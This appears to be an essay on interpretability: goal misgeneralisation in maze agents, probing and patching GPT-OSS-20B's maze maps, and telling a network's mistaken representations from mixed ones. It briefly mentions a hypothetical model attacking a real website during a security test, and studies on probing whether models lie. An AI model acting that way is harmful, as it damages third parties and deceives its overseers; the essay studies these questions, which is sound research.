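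A network can keep pursuing a stand-in even when doing so sometimes fails during training. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, so the corner no longer reliably marked its location. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. The researchers suggest that networks may favour stand-ins that are simpler to learn than the real target, or that give more frequent signs of progress, as keys do.

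A system can also do well in training without representing any goal, for example by memorising one route through a maze. To recognise such cases, Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path through a small grid to estimate the probability that it was heading for some square rather than following a fixed set of responses. The probability was 0.9999 when an agent went competently to the place where the target used to be, and 0.07 when an agent had memorised a route and then had to start from a different place.

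Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But networks that start from different random weights can store the same solution in different places, so we can infer little from the probe's failure about whether the activations of any one network represent a goal.

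The coin agent may belong in this last group. An agent that steers towards the end of the level should stop when it gets there, but this one ran on through the permeable wall, as if it had only a habit of going right. Researchers could test this with levels where the only route to the end starts with a long walk to the left. An agent whose goal is the end of the level should sometimes take that route, while an agent with only the habit should get stuck at the first obstacle. *CoinRun* describes one situation in which the standard agent did get stuck, while an agent that had kept learning without reward turned back and collected the coin.

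## Wrong beliefs or missing goal: a language model agent in a grid world

Researchers had to infer the coin agent's goal from its training and behaviour, but a language model agent can be given its goal in words. If it then makes a wrong move, it may have wrong beliefs about its surroundings, or it may not be pursuing that goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these two explanations apart in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights.

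The model had to find its way through square mazes. The prompt contained the whole maze as text, with one symbol per cell, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out its reasoning, chose one move (up, down, left or right) and received the updated maze. The mazes were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes without loops. A move was optimal if it began a shortest route to the goal. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal, and the share was lower in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

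Behaviour alone can't explain the other 13%. Someone who follows an old map into a closed road is still trying to get home, and their turn was right according to the map. Similarly, a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze the model represents. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read that maze from the model's activations.

### Reading a map from the activations

They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and labelled the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the maze. Labelling every cell produced a map. When the probe was a small neural network, it labelled around 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% at best, in mazes 11 cells wide. The paper gives 39.1% for a linear probe in the same setting, but the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives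 31.6% for that size and 39.1% for the largest mazes.

The map showed roughly where the agent and the goal were. In the largest mazes, the probe labeled 87% of the real goal cells as goals, but only 7% of the cells it labeled as goals were real, so it marked about twelve cells for each real goal. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was correct in 80% of the smallest mazes and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two steps from the real goal. The probe also missed between 17% and 33% of the walls, depending on maze size, and one missing wall can make the map show a shortcut that doesn't exist.

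Some of this accuracy may come from the probe. A ring of wall encloses each maze, and in the smallest mazes it makes up 24 of the 49 cells. A flexible probe can learn to label these cells from their coordinates and the maze's size alone. The paper doesn't report the score of a probe given only those inputs, which would show how much such regularities contribute.

The linear probe's low score is weak evidence for Arghal and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, because a linear probe of this design could hardly recover a map from any activations. It adds one contribution from the activations to another from the coordinates, so in a given maze the activations change a label's score by the same amount in every cell. The probe can only divide the maze into a few regions with straight edges. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead fitted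 separate linear weights for each cell. They used the same model in 5×5 mazes that it discovered as it moved, and the probe had to label each cell as open, blocked or not yet seen. It labelled 96% of cells correctly and got the whole map right 72% of the time. Always guessing the most common label for each position gets about 61% of cells right and no whole maps.

### One wrong move on two maps

To find the best move on a decoded map, Arghal and colleagues placed the agent and the goal each in its most probable cell. They then used A*, a search method that finds a shortest route to the goal by repeatedly extending the route with the lowest estimated total length. This estimate adds the steps taken so far to the steps that would remain if there were no walls.

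The following invented example shows how the two maps can differ. A is the agent, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell. The outer walls are not shown.

```
Real maze      Decoded map

A . # G        A . . G
. # # .        . # # .
. . . .        . . . .
```

In the real maze, the shortest route is two steps down, three right and two up. A step right leads into a dead end. But the probe has labelled one wall as open, so the shortest route on the decoded map is three steps right. If the model steps right, its move is wrong in the real maze but optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of wrong moves that are optimal on the decoded map.

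On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map. The recovery rate averaged 57.9%, ranging from 88.4% in mazes with few walls to 37.4% in the densest ones. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the model's failures came from inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The example also shows a weakness in this inference. Suppose the model represented the wall correctly but stepped right because it tends to head straight for the goal. If the probe missed the wall, the move would still count as recovered. A probe that often misses walls will make direct routes look open, so it will recover many errors of any system that tends to head straight for the goal, regardless of what the system represents.

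### Does the decoded map explain the moves?

If the model acted on the decoded map, more of its moves should be right on that map than in the real maze. Slightly fewer were, 82.5% compared with about 87%. In mazes without inner walls, the model never made a wrong move, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse of the recovery rate, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right in the real maze. The table uses these percentages to estimate the number of moves of each kind per 1,000.

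| | Smallest mazes (7×7) | Largest mazes (15×15) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the real maze | 27 | 213 |
| Of these, optimal on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| Wrong on the decoded map | 99 | 215 |
| Of these, optimal in the real maze | 86 | 131 |

In the smallest mazes, far more of the model's moves can be explained only by the real maze than only by the decoded map. In the largest mazes, the two numbers are about equal. The decoded map doesn't predict the model's moves better than the maze printed in the prompt, though it may still reveal the cause of some errors.

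Some recovered moves must also match by chance, and the paper gives no estimate of how many. If the best move on a map were picked at random from the four, it would match a given wrong move 25% of the time. In open areas two moves are often equally good, so the figure would be closer to 50%. Chance matches would therefore be more common in mazes with fewer walls, where the recovery rate was also highest. Chance alone can't explain a rate of 88.4%, but chance and missed walls together might explain much of it.

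The recovery rate also depends on the probe's accuracy. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts produce different activations in a transformer, so a perfect probe could in principle reconstruct the real maze every time. The recovery rate would then be zero by definition, even if the model had been acting on a false picture of the maze. Before attributing an error to the model's representation, researchers need evidence that the model uses the map in the form the probe decodes.

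Arghal and colleagues reply to part of this by arguing that choosing a single most likely cell for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty, and that the model is better described as planning over several possible positions. When they compared its moves with sets of the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the test is biased towards it. Each extra position can make another move count as optimal, so the score would tend to rise even if the extra positions were arbitrary. For example, if the possible goals lie on both sides of the agent, steps to the left and to the right could both count as optimal.

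A stricter test weighs the positions by their probabilities to find the single move that is best overall. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied this test to 3,194 decisions by the same model in one 9×9 maze with a key and a locked door. They used the model's choices to infer how much it valued each situation, then measured how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under the decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. When every probe was correct, the losses were no smaller (0.51 and 0.29), so wrong decoded beliefs can't explain all of the inconsistency. The inferred values are a weak basis for firm conclusions, however, because they predicted only 29% of the model's choices among four moves in new situations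 before reasoning, and 45% after it.

### Changing the map inside the model

A more direct test is to change the represented maze and see whether the model moves differently. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied activations from a run on one maze into a run on the other, a method called patching. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including patches at the layer and positions from which the main probe had decoded its map. Patching every layer at once changed the move, but only at the maze's symbols or just before the model's answer.

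We can learn little about the decoded map from the successful patches. Replacing the activations at the maze symbols in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other maze, and replacing those just before the answer is almost the same as giving it the other answer. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information the model uses is distributed over many layers. The map at the end of the prompt may instead be largely a by-product, because the model can still read the maze symbols while it reasons. In either case, the patching doesn't show that the model uses the map, so it doesn't establish that the map meets Harding's second requirement for a representation.

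Single-layer patches can work on other spatial tasks. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reliably shifted its output towards the altered path. For GPT-OSS-20B, the written reasoning seems to matter more. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model a maze with part of its reasoning from another decision, it assigned the move from that decision a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Pushing its activations in a direction associated with a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

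### Right about the maze and still wrong

Other studies suggest that agents often make mistakes without misrepresenting their surroundings. Luo and colleagues trained probes to predict how far each possible move would leave GPT-OSS-20B from the goal, given the cells it had seen so far. The model preferred a worse move in 37.7% of situations, and in nearly all of these the probe ranked the best move first. This seems to contradict the recovery rate of 57.9% for the same model. Luo and colleagues used smaller mazes and listed every known cell in the prompt, so the model may have represented the mazes more accurately. But their more accurate probe also found far fewer false beliefs that could explain the mistakes, as one would expect if some of the errors in the earlier maps came from the earlier probe.

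The model may not use the distance that the probe decoded, since changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's moves. Luo and colleagues then recorded how the activations changed when they marked a cell in the prompt as blocked instead of free, and used those changes to steer the model towards the better move. Its success rate on 100 new mazes rose from 58% to 64%.

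*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may capture only part of the representation that governs an action. If so, a bad move alongside an accurate probe reading would not show that the model had ignored what it knew. In response, the paper reports the same gap between models' actions and the beliefs they state in words. Okcu and colleagues describe three such cases, in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked the way.

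Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found the same pattern in a much larger test without looking at activations. They asked eighteen systems to choose an agent's next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about its situation. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues warn that this points to a faulty decision only if the facts asked about are enough to determine a correct action. For example, an agent that correctly reports its position may still be wrong about a wall it was never asked about.

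### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether objects that look like goals distract the model. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

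The 75% figure is less striking given that only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal and that, in an open area, roughly half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given cell. The model's preference for the route with the key is better evidence that the key attracts it, since an agent with no preference should choose each route about half the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also contribute, because even in the mazes without a door it included an explanation of how keys work and the line "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". A model that picks up the key may be applying that line too broadly, or it may wrongly represent the maze as having a locked door. If the second explanation is right, picking up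 the useless key is another case of acting on a false belief. A probe for the door could test this explanation.

If the model had a second goal, it should do more than take occasional detours. It should go further out of its way for a key when necessary, find new routes when someone blocks the old one, and keep doing so when the prompt says that keys are useless. Researchers could also rename the key "lamp" and remove the instructions about doors. If the model then ignored the object, the word "key" or the instructions would explain the attraction better than a goal of collecting objects. So far, a learned association seems more likely than a second goal, and the attraction is much weaker than in Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent.

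Because the prompt sets the goal, these experiments give only indirect evidence of what training selected for. They can show whether the model pursues an instruction sensibly, but its developers didn't train it specifically to solve these mazes, and training on quite different tasks may have shaped the activations that a probe decodes as a map. Networks trained on mazes would allow a more direct test. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes earlier studies of such networks, which found linear representations of how a maze's cells connect and evidence that these representations affect the output. If such a network represented a wall as open and took a wrong turn as a result, the representation would have failed to guide it through the maze, which is plausibly the function that training selected it for.

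## How to read an internal representation that may be mistaken

Researchers who examine a trained network usually have a feature and a list of the inputs that activate it, and seldom have something like a maze to compare the network's states with. In an invented example, a network sorts photographs by the animal they show, and one of its features fires on 1,000 test pictures. Of these, 820 show horses, 120 show cows at night and 60 show other things, such as a sofa and a rocky hillside. A researcher could call the feature a horse detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of horses and of cows at night.

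A count of mismatches should include the pictures on which the feature did not fire. Among the firings alone, the second label fits better, with 60 mismatches against 180 for the first. But suppose the test set contains 850 horses and 400 night cows, so that the feature missed 30 horses and 280 night cows. It is then wrong about 210 pictures if it is a horse detector, and about 370 if it is a detector of horses and night cows. Narrowing the second label to "horses, and night cows with a horse-like outline" would bring its count down to 90. A longer label can always be made to fit better, so the researcher needs other kinds of evidence.

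| Evidence | A horse detector that errs | A detector of horses and night cows |
|---|---|---|
| What later parts do with the firing | They treat the cow as a horse | They respond in a way that also suits cows |
| Silencing the feature on the 120 cows | The loss falls | The loss rises |
| A clearer view of the cow, still at night | The firing fades | The firing continues |
| More training on such pictures | The firing fades | The firing continues |
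| Training data | Few or no night cows, or a separate label for them | Many night cows, which it paid to treat like horses |

Each of these tests can mislead.

### What later parts do with the firing

If the firing makes the answer "horse" more probable and activates features for manes and saddles, even when the picture shows a cow, later parts of the network are processing the cow as a horse. If the firing only helps activate a farmyard feature, the second label fits better.

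In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of this kind for neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and how later ones use its output, then grouped firings that play similar roles into "modes". The horse feature would have two modes if it were activated by manes and long legs in one set of pictures and by horns and darkness in the other, and if later parts of the network used the two kinds of activation differently. A single mode would fit the error reading, because a false firing normally works the same way inside the network as a correct one.

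A single mode would also fit a third reading, in which the feature responds to something that horses and night cows share. The best-known example of a neuron with mixed meanings is one in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined it and concluded that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, the neuron detects one thing, and its response to cars was not a mistake. To test this reading for the horse feature, the researcher could show the network plain black silhouettes and see whether they activate the feature as strongly as horses do.

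How strongly a feature fires may also matter. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the activations at four different strengths. If the horse feature reaches 6 for horses and only 2 for night cows, later parts of the network could in principle treat the weak firing as a sign of something else. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result doesn't show that networks use their own features this way. But if they do, a researcher who tests the feature only at full strength would miss it.

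### Would the loss fall without the firing?

A more direct test uses the training objective. The researcher silences the feature on chosen pictures and measures the change in the loss. Suppose this raises the average loss on the 820 pictures of horses from 0.3 to 1.1 but lowers it on the 120 pictures of cows at night from 0.9 to 0.5. Training then kept the feature because it reduces the loss on horses, even though its response to the cows increases the loss. If silencing the feature had raised the loss on the cows as well, training would have favored both responses.

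Training can preserve firings that increase the loss, just as it kept the alarm's false alarms. Suppose training could only raise the threshold, and that this would stop 60 of the firings on cows and 90 of those on horses. With the same average changes in loss, the total loss would fall by 24 on the cows and rise by 72 on the horses, so training will not raise the threshold. The firings on cows are false, but an ideal observer limited to the same evidence might have made the same mistakes.

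In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran a loss test on the connections inside a small language model, removing them one at a time and measuring the average change in loss over a large amount of text. One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model reads in pieces. The piece after "IN" should be "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only do harm, but it persists because other parts of the model outweigh it. It therefore hardly affects the output, and training does little to remove it.

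Turner and colleagues explain such connections as interference, a side effect of passing many connections through a space with few dimensions. Interference among the feature's input connections may also be why it responds to the sofa and the hillside. In that case, nothing about a sofa resembles a horse, and the response is not useful to any later part of the network. Turner and colleagues also found that the connections with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, so a response that strongly affects the output is less likely to be interference than one that barely does.

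A single connection usually helps on some words and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to tell whether it helped or hurt overall. The 120 cow pictures may be too few. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 2 across pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall of 0.4 runs from 0.04 to 0.76, which barely excludes zero.

Other parts of the network can compensate for a feature's error, which is a more serious problem because more data won't remove it. Suppose the network computes a horse score, which should be 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and its correct value. For a cow at night, the feature adds 1 to the score, and a later part that has learned to recognise cows at night by other signs subtracts 1.

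| On a night cow | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts active | 0 | 0 |
| Only the feature silenced | −1 | 0.5 |
| Only the later part silenced | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both silenced | 0 | 0 |

The feature's response to cows is useful only because a later part of the network compensates for it. Silencing the feature alone raises the loss, but the network would do equally well on these pictures without either. The researcher can discover this by silencing both together, but has to know about the later part first. If the later part took its signal from the feature instead, silencing the feature would silence both, the loss would not change, and the response would look harmless. A backup detector might also take over when the feature is silenced, which would make even the feature's response to horses look useless.

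One remedy is to turn the feature off for cows at night and train the later parts of the network for a while. If the loss returns to its old level, the later parts had only been correcting for the feature. However, the extra training changes the network, so the result applies to a slightly different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

### Clearer pictures, longer training and the training data

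To tell whether the feature detects only horses or both horses and night cows, the researcher needs pictures that are still plainly taken at night but show the cow more clearly, for example with its horns outlined against the moon. A horse detector should stop firing on these, while a detector of horses and night cows should continue. Brightening the 120 pictures to look like daylight should remove an error caused by darkness, but it would not distinguish the two labels. A cow in daylight is neither a horse nor a night cow, so the feature should stop firing under either label.

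Versions of the network saved during training provide similar evidence. If the feature fired on 300 of the 400 night cows halfway through training and on 120 at the end, while its response to horses stayed the same, training was weakening the response to cows. If the count had stopped falling, it would be harder to interpret, because a detector with the best possible threshold also keeps producing false alarms.

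A neuron can come to respond to more inputs during training without making more errors. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history shows that training extended the neuron's original function to a related one, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it mixed, or call its response to the full phrase a mistake.

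The training data can settle some cases quickly. If the data contained no cows at night, training can't have selected the feature for detecting them. If it contained thousands, labelled "cow", training penalised each firing that led to the answer "horse". If the network only had to separate livestock from wild animals, treating cows and horses alike helped. And if annotators had mistakenly labelled night cows "horse", every test based on the loss would favour reading the feature as "horse or night cow", although the people who built the network would still want it fixed.

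### The trap in true labels

Many researchers would skip these tests and train a probe on correctly labelled pictures to find out whether the network represents a horse. The probe may well classify nearly all of the 120 cows as "no horse", even though the network labels them "horse". This result would not be enough to show that the network knows these are cows and gives the wrong answer anyway.

That conclusion may be entirely wrong. The activations also carry information about horns and darkness, and the probe can combine it with the horse feature in a way that no later part of the network does. Probes usually don't show that the network uses the information they read, but training on true labels creates a worse problem because it favors agreement with the world. If one direction contains the network's mistake and another avoids it, training will select the second, so a more accurate probe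 may reveal less about what the network gets wrong.

The same problem arises when researchers try to find out what language models believe. Williams and colleagues describe two 2023 studies, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues, which showed that a probe could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's internal belief, and used the word "lying" in their title. But a lie requires the speaker to disbelieve the statement. If a model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and a probe trained on accurate labels classifies the statement as false, the model may be lying, or it may be mistaken and the probe may have detected the truth from something other than the model's belief.

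Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 statements and is wrong about 50 of them. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match the truth on 950 statements. If a probe matched the truth on all 1,000, it would have misread the model's 50 mistaken beliefs, which are the most important ones to know about.

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the early probes generalised badly, for instance from plain statements to their negations. They also argued that a state that carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it to guide behaviour in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with new sets of statements, and intervened on the activations to check that the directions they found affected the model's output appropriately.

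Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for a belief-like state in a language model. It should be accurate, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false. It should be uniform, meaning that the model encodes belief in the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use it. In their view, the more fully a state meets these standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

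Accuracy helps a researcher find the right direction, even when the goal is to find false beliefs, because a state that was wrong about everything would give us little reason to think that it was about those things. But it is a mistake to demand accuracy on every statement. A researcher could fit the probe only to statements that the model gets right however the question is worded, and then apply it to the disputed ones.

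The probe could still be tracking truth rather than belief, because the two coincide on all the statements used to fit it, much as horses and horse-shaped outlines did in the horse detector's training pictures. The other standards help to rule this out. If the probe indicates that the model believes Sydney is Australia's capital, it should also indicate that the model rejects "Sydney is not Australia's capital". Changing the state should change related answers, such as which city the model names as the seat of parliament.

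Burns and colleagues avoided the problem with true labels by instead looking for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. But negating a sentence reverses many things besides belief, including whether most people would say it, so this consistency is not enough on its own to identify a belief. A probe trained on the model's own answers will find mistakes, because its training labels include them, but it may find only the state that immediately precedes the answer, and so be unable to detect a lie. Comparing it with a probe trained on true labels is still useful, because the cases where they disagree are the ones worth testing by intervention.

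### Is it enough to know what a part does?

Some interpretability researchers see no need to decide whether a representation is mistaken. They think the aim is to know what activates each part of a network and what that part causes. If someone knows that a feature fires for horses and for some cows seen at night, and that this leads the network to answer "horse", they can already predict its behaviour on those inputs. These researchers therefore consider it a question about words whether the cows are errors or part of the feature's meaning.

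This would be a good objection if researchers knew what each part does in every circumstance, but they have only a list of 1,000 pictures, and the two labels lead to different predictions about other pictures. Under the error label, a better night camera should remove most of the wrong answers, and a deer in fog may produce new ones, while under the mixed label the camera should change little. The right repair also depends on the label. If a farm robot uses the feature to stop for large animals, retraining it to ignore cows would remove a response the robot needs.

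The same distinction matters for much more serious failures. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of unwanted behaviour by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model attacks a real website during a security test. It may have represented the site as part of the exercise, or it may have represented it as real and attacked anyway. Clearer information about where the exercise ends would help with the first failure but not the second. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to tell the two apart, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

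A defender of the objection can reply that all these predictions are about what the network does. That seems right, and if two labels led to the same predictions for every new input and every repair, a researcher could choose either. But what a part does then includes how it would respond to inputs nobody has tried and changes nobody has made. To predict those responses, the researcher needs a view about which firings explain why the part is there.

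### A label that nothing could refute

Treating mismatches as errors can also make a label too easy to defend. A part of a network can be wrong most of the time and keep its function, so no number of mismatches is enough to refute the label "horse detector". A researcher who was free to call any mismatch an error could apply that label to a feature that fired on 120 horses and 820 sofas.

Landau and Keren describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model. In a big enough network, some feature will roughly match almost any label, and a researcher who too readily treats the mismatches as the network's errors can wrongly conclude that the feature represents the labeled property.

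The remedy is to make "error" a claim that can fail. For the horse feature, this could work as follows:

1. Before seeing any new results, the researcher writes down what the feature is for, what fools it, and what result would make them abandon the label. Here, the feature is for horses, and an animal with a horse-like outline in poor light fools it.
2. People who don't know when the feature fires rate 400 new pictures of night cows for how much they look like horses.
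3. The researcher runs the network on these pictures. If the label is right, the firings should be concentrated among the most horse-like cows, at perhaps 55% of the upper half and 5% of the lower half. If the feature detects night cows as such, it should fire on about 30% of each half.
4. The researcher gives a rival label, such as "brown things", the same allowance for errors. If it does as well, the allowance was too generous.

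The narrower label "horses, and night cows with a horse-like outline" would also pass step 3, so the researcher still needs the evidence from later parts and from the loss. But the procedure could show the label to be wrong, and it limits what the label can explain. Nothing in step 1 covers the sofa or the hillside. If the 60 other pictures show no animals with a horse-like outline, the researcher should list those firings as unexplained, because calling them errors would only protect the label.

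### Neurons with one meaning

In late 2026, several studies argued that the neurons of language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If these figures are correct, a researcher who finds a neuron with a puzzling mixture of inputs should be slower to conclude that it has several unrelated meanings.

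They don't measure how often neurons are mistaken, and Cammarata usually explains a firing that doesn't fit by finding a wider or better description of what the neuron does. One neuron responds to the Titanic and fires more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of its firings seemed unrelated to ships because the labelling tool had looked only at the preceding words, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would be the next word.

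That discovery shows why nobody should call a firing an error before looking at what comes next. But a label widened to cover its errors is as hard to refute as one whose errors are excused. If "horses" is widened to "horses and things that look like them at night", the feature again has one function and no mistakes. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes stronger criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks it gives an unrealistic picture of how little researchers understand.

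Tigges and colleagues put descriptions of neurons to a harder test. Given only a neuron's description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These tests can refute a bad description. But if descriptions are scored by how well they predict firing, "horses and night cows" will score higher than "horses", whether or not the neuron fires at cows by mistake. A description such as "horses, but cows in poor light activate it by mistake" would predict the same firings and also separate what the neuron represents from what activates it in error.

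Many firings that don't fit a label are weak, but how weak they must be before a researcher can ignore them varies from model to model. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, allowed the same rise in loss and found that the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons active on each token.

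Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, leave more room for a representation to be mistaken, because they look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although its inputs alone suggest a mixture of concepts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

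By this method, a neuron that contributes "horse" when the picture shows a cow has one meaning and has, in a clear sense, applied it to the wrong animal. The 1% figure doesn't include such cases because it measures how many concepts a neuron contributes, not whether they fit the input. To count mistakes, someone would have to collect the passages in which the neuron promotes "John" and check whether John is the right name. If the neuron also promoted "John" in a passage about who wrote the third Gospel, which was Luke, it would be wrong but would still have a single meaning.
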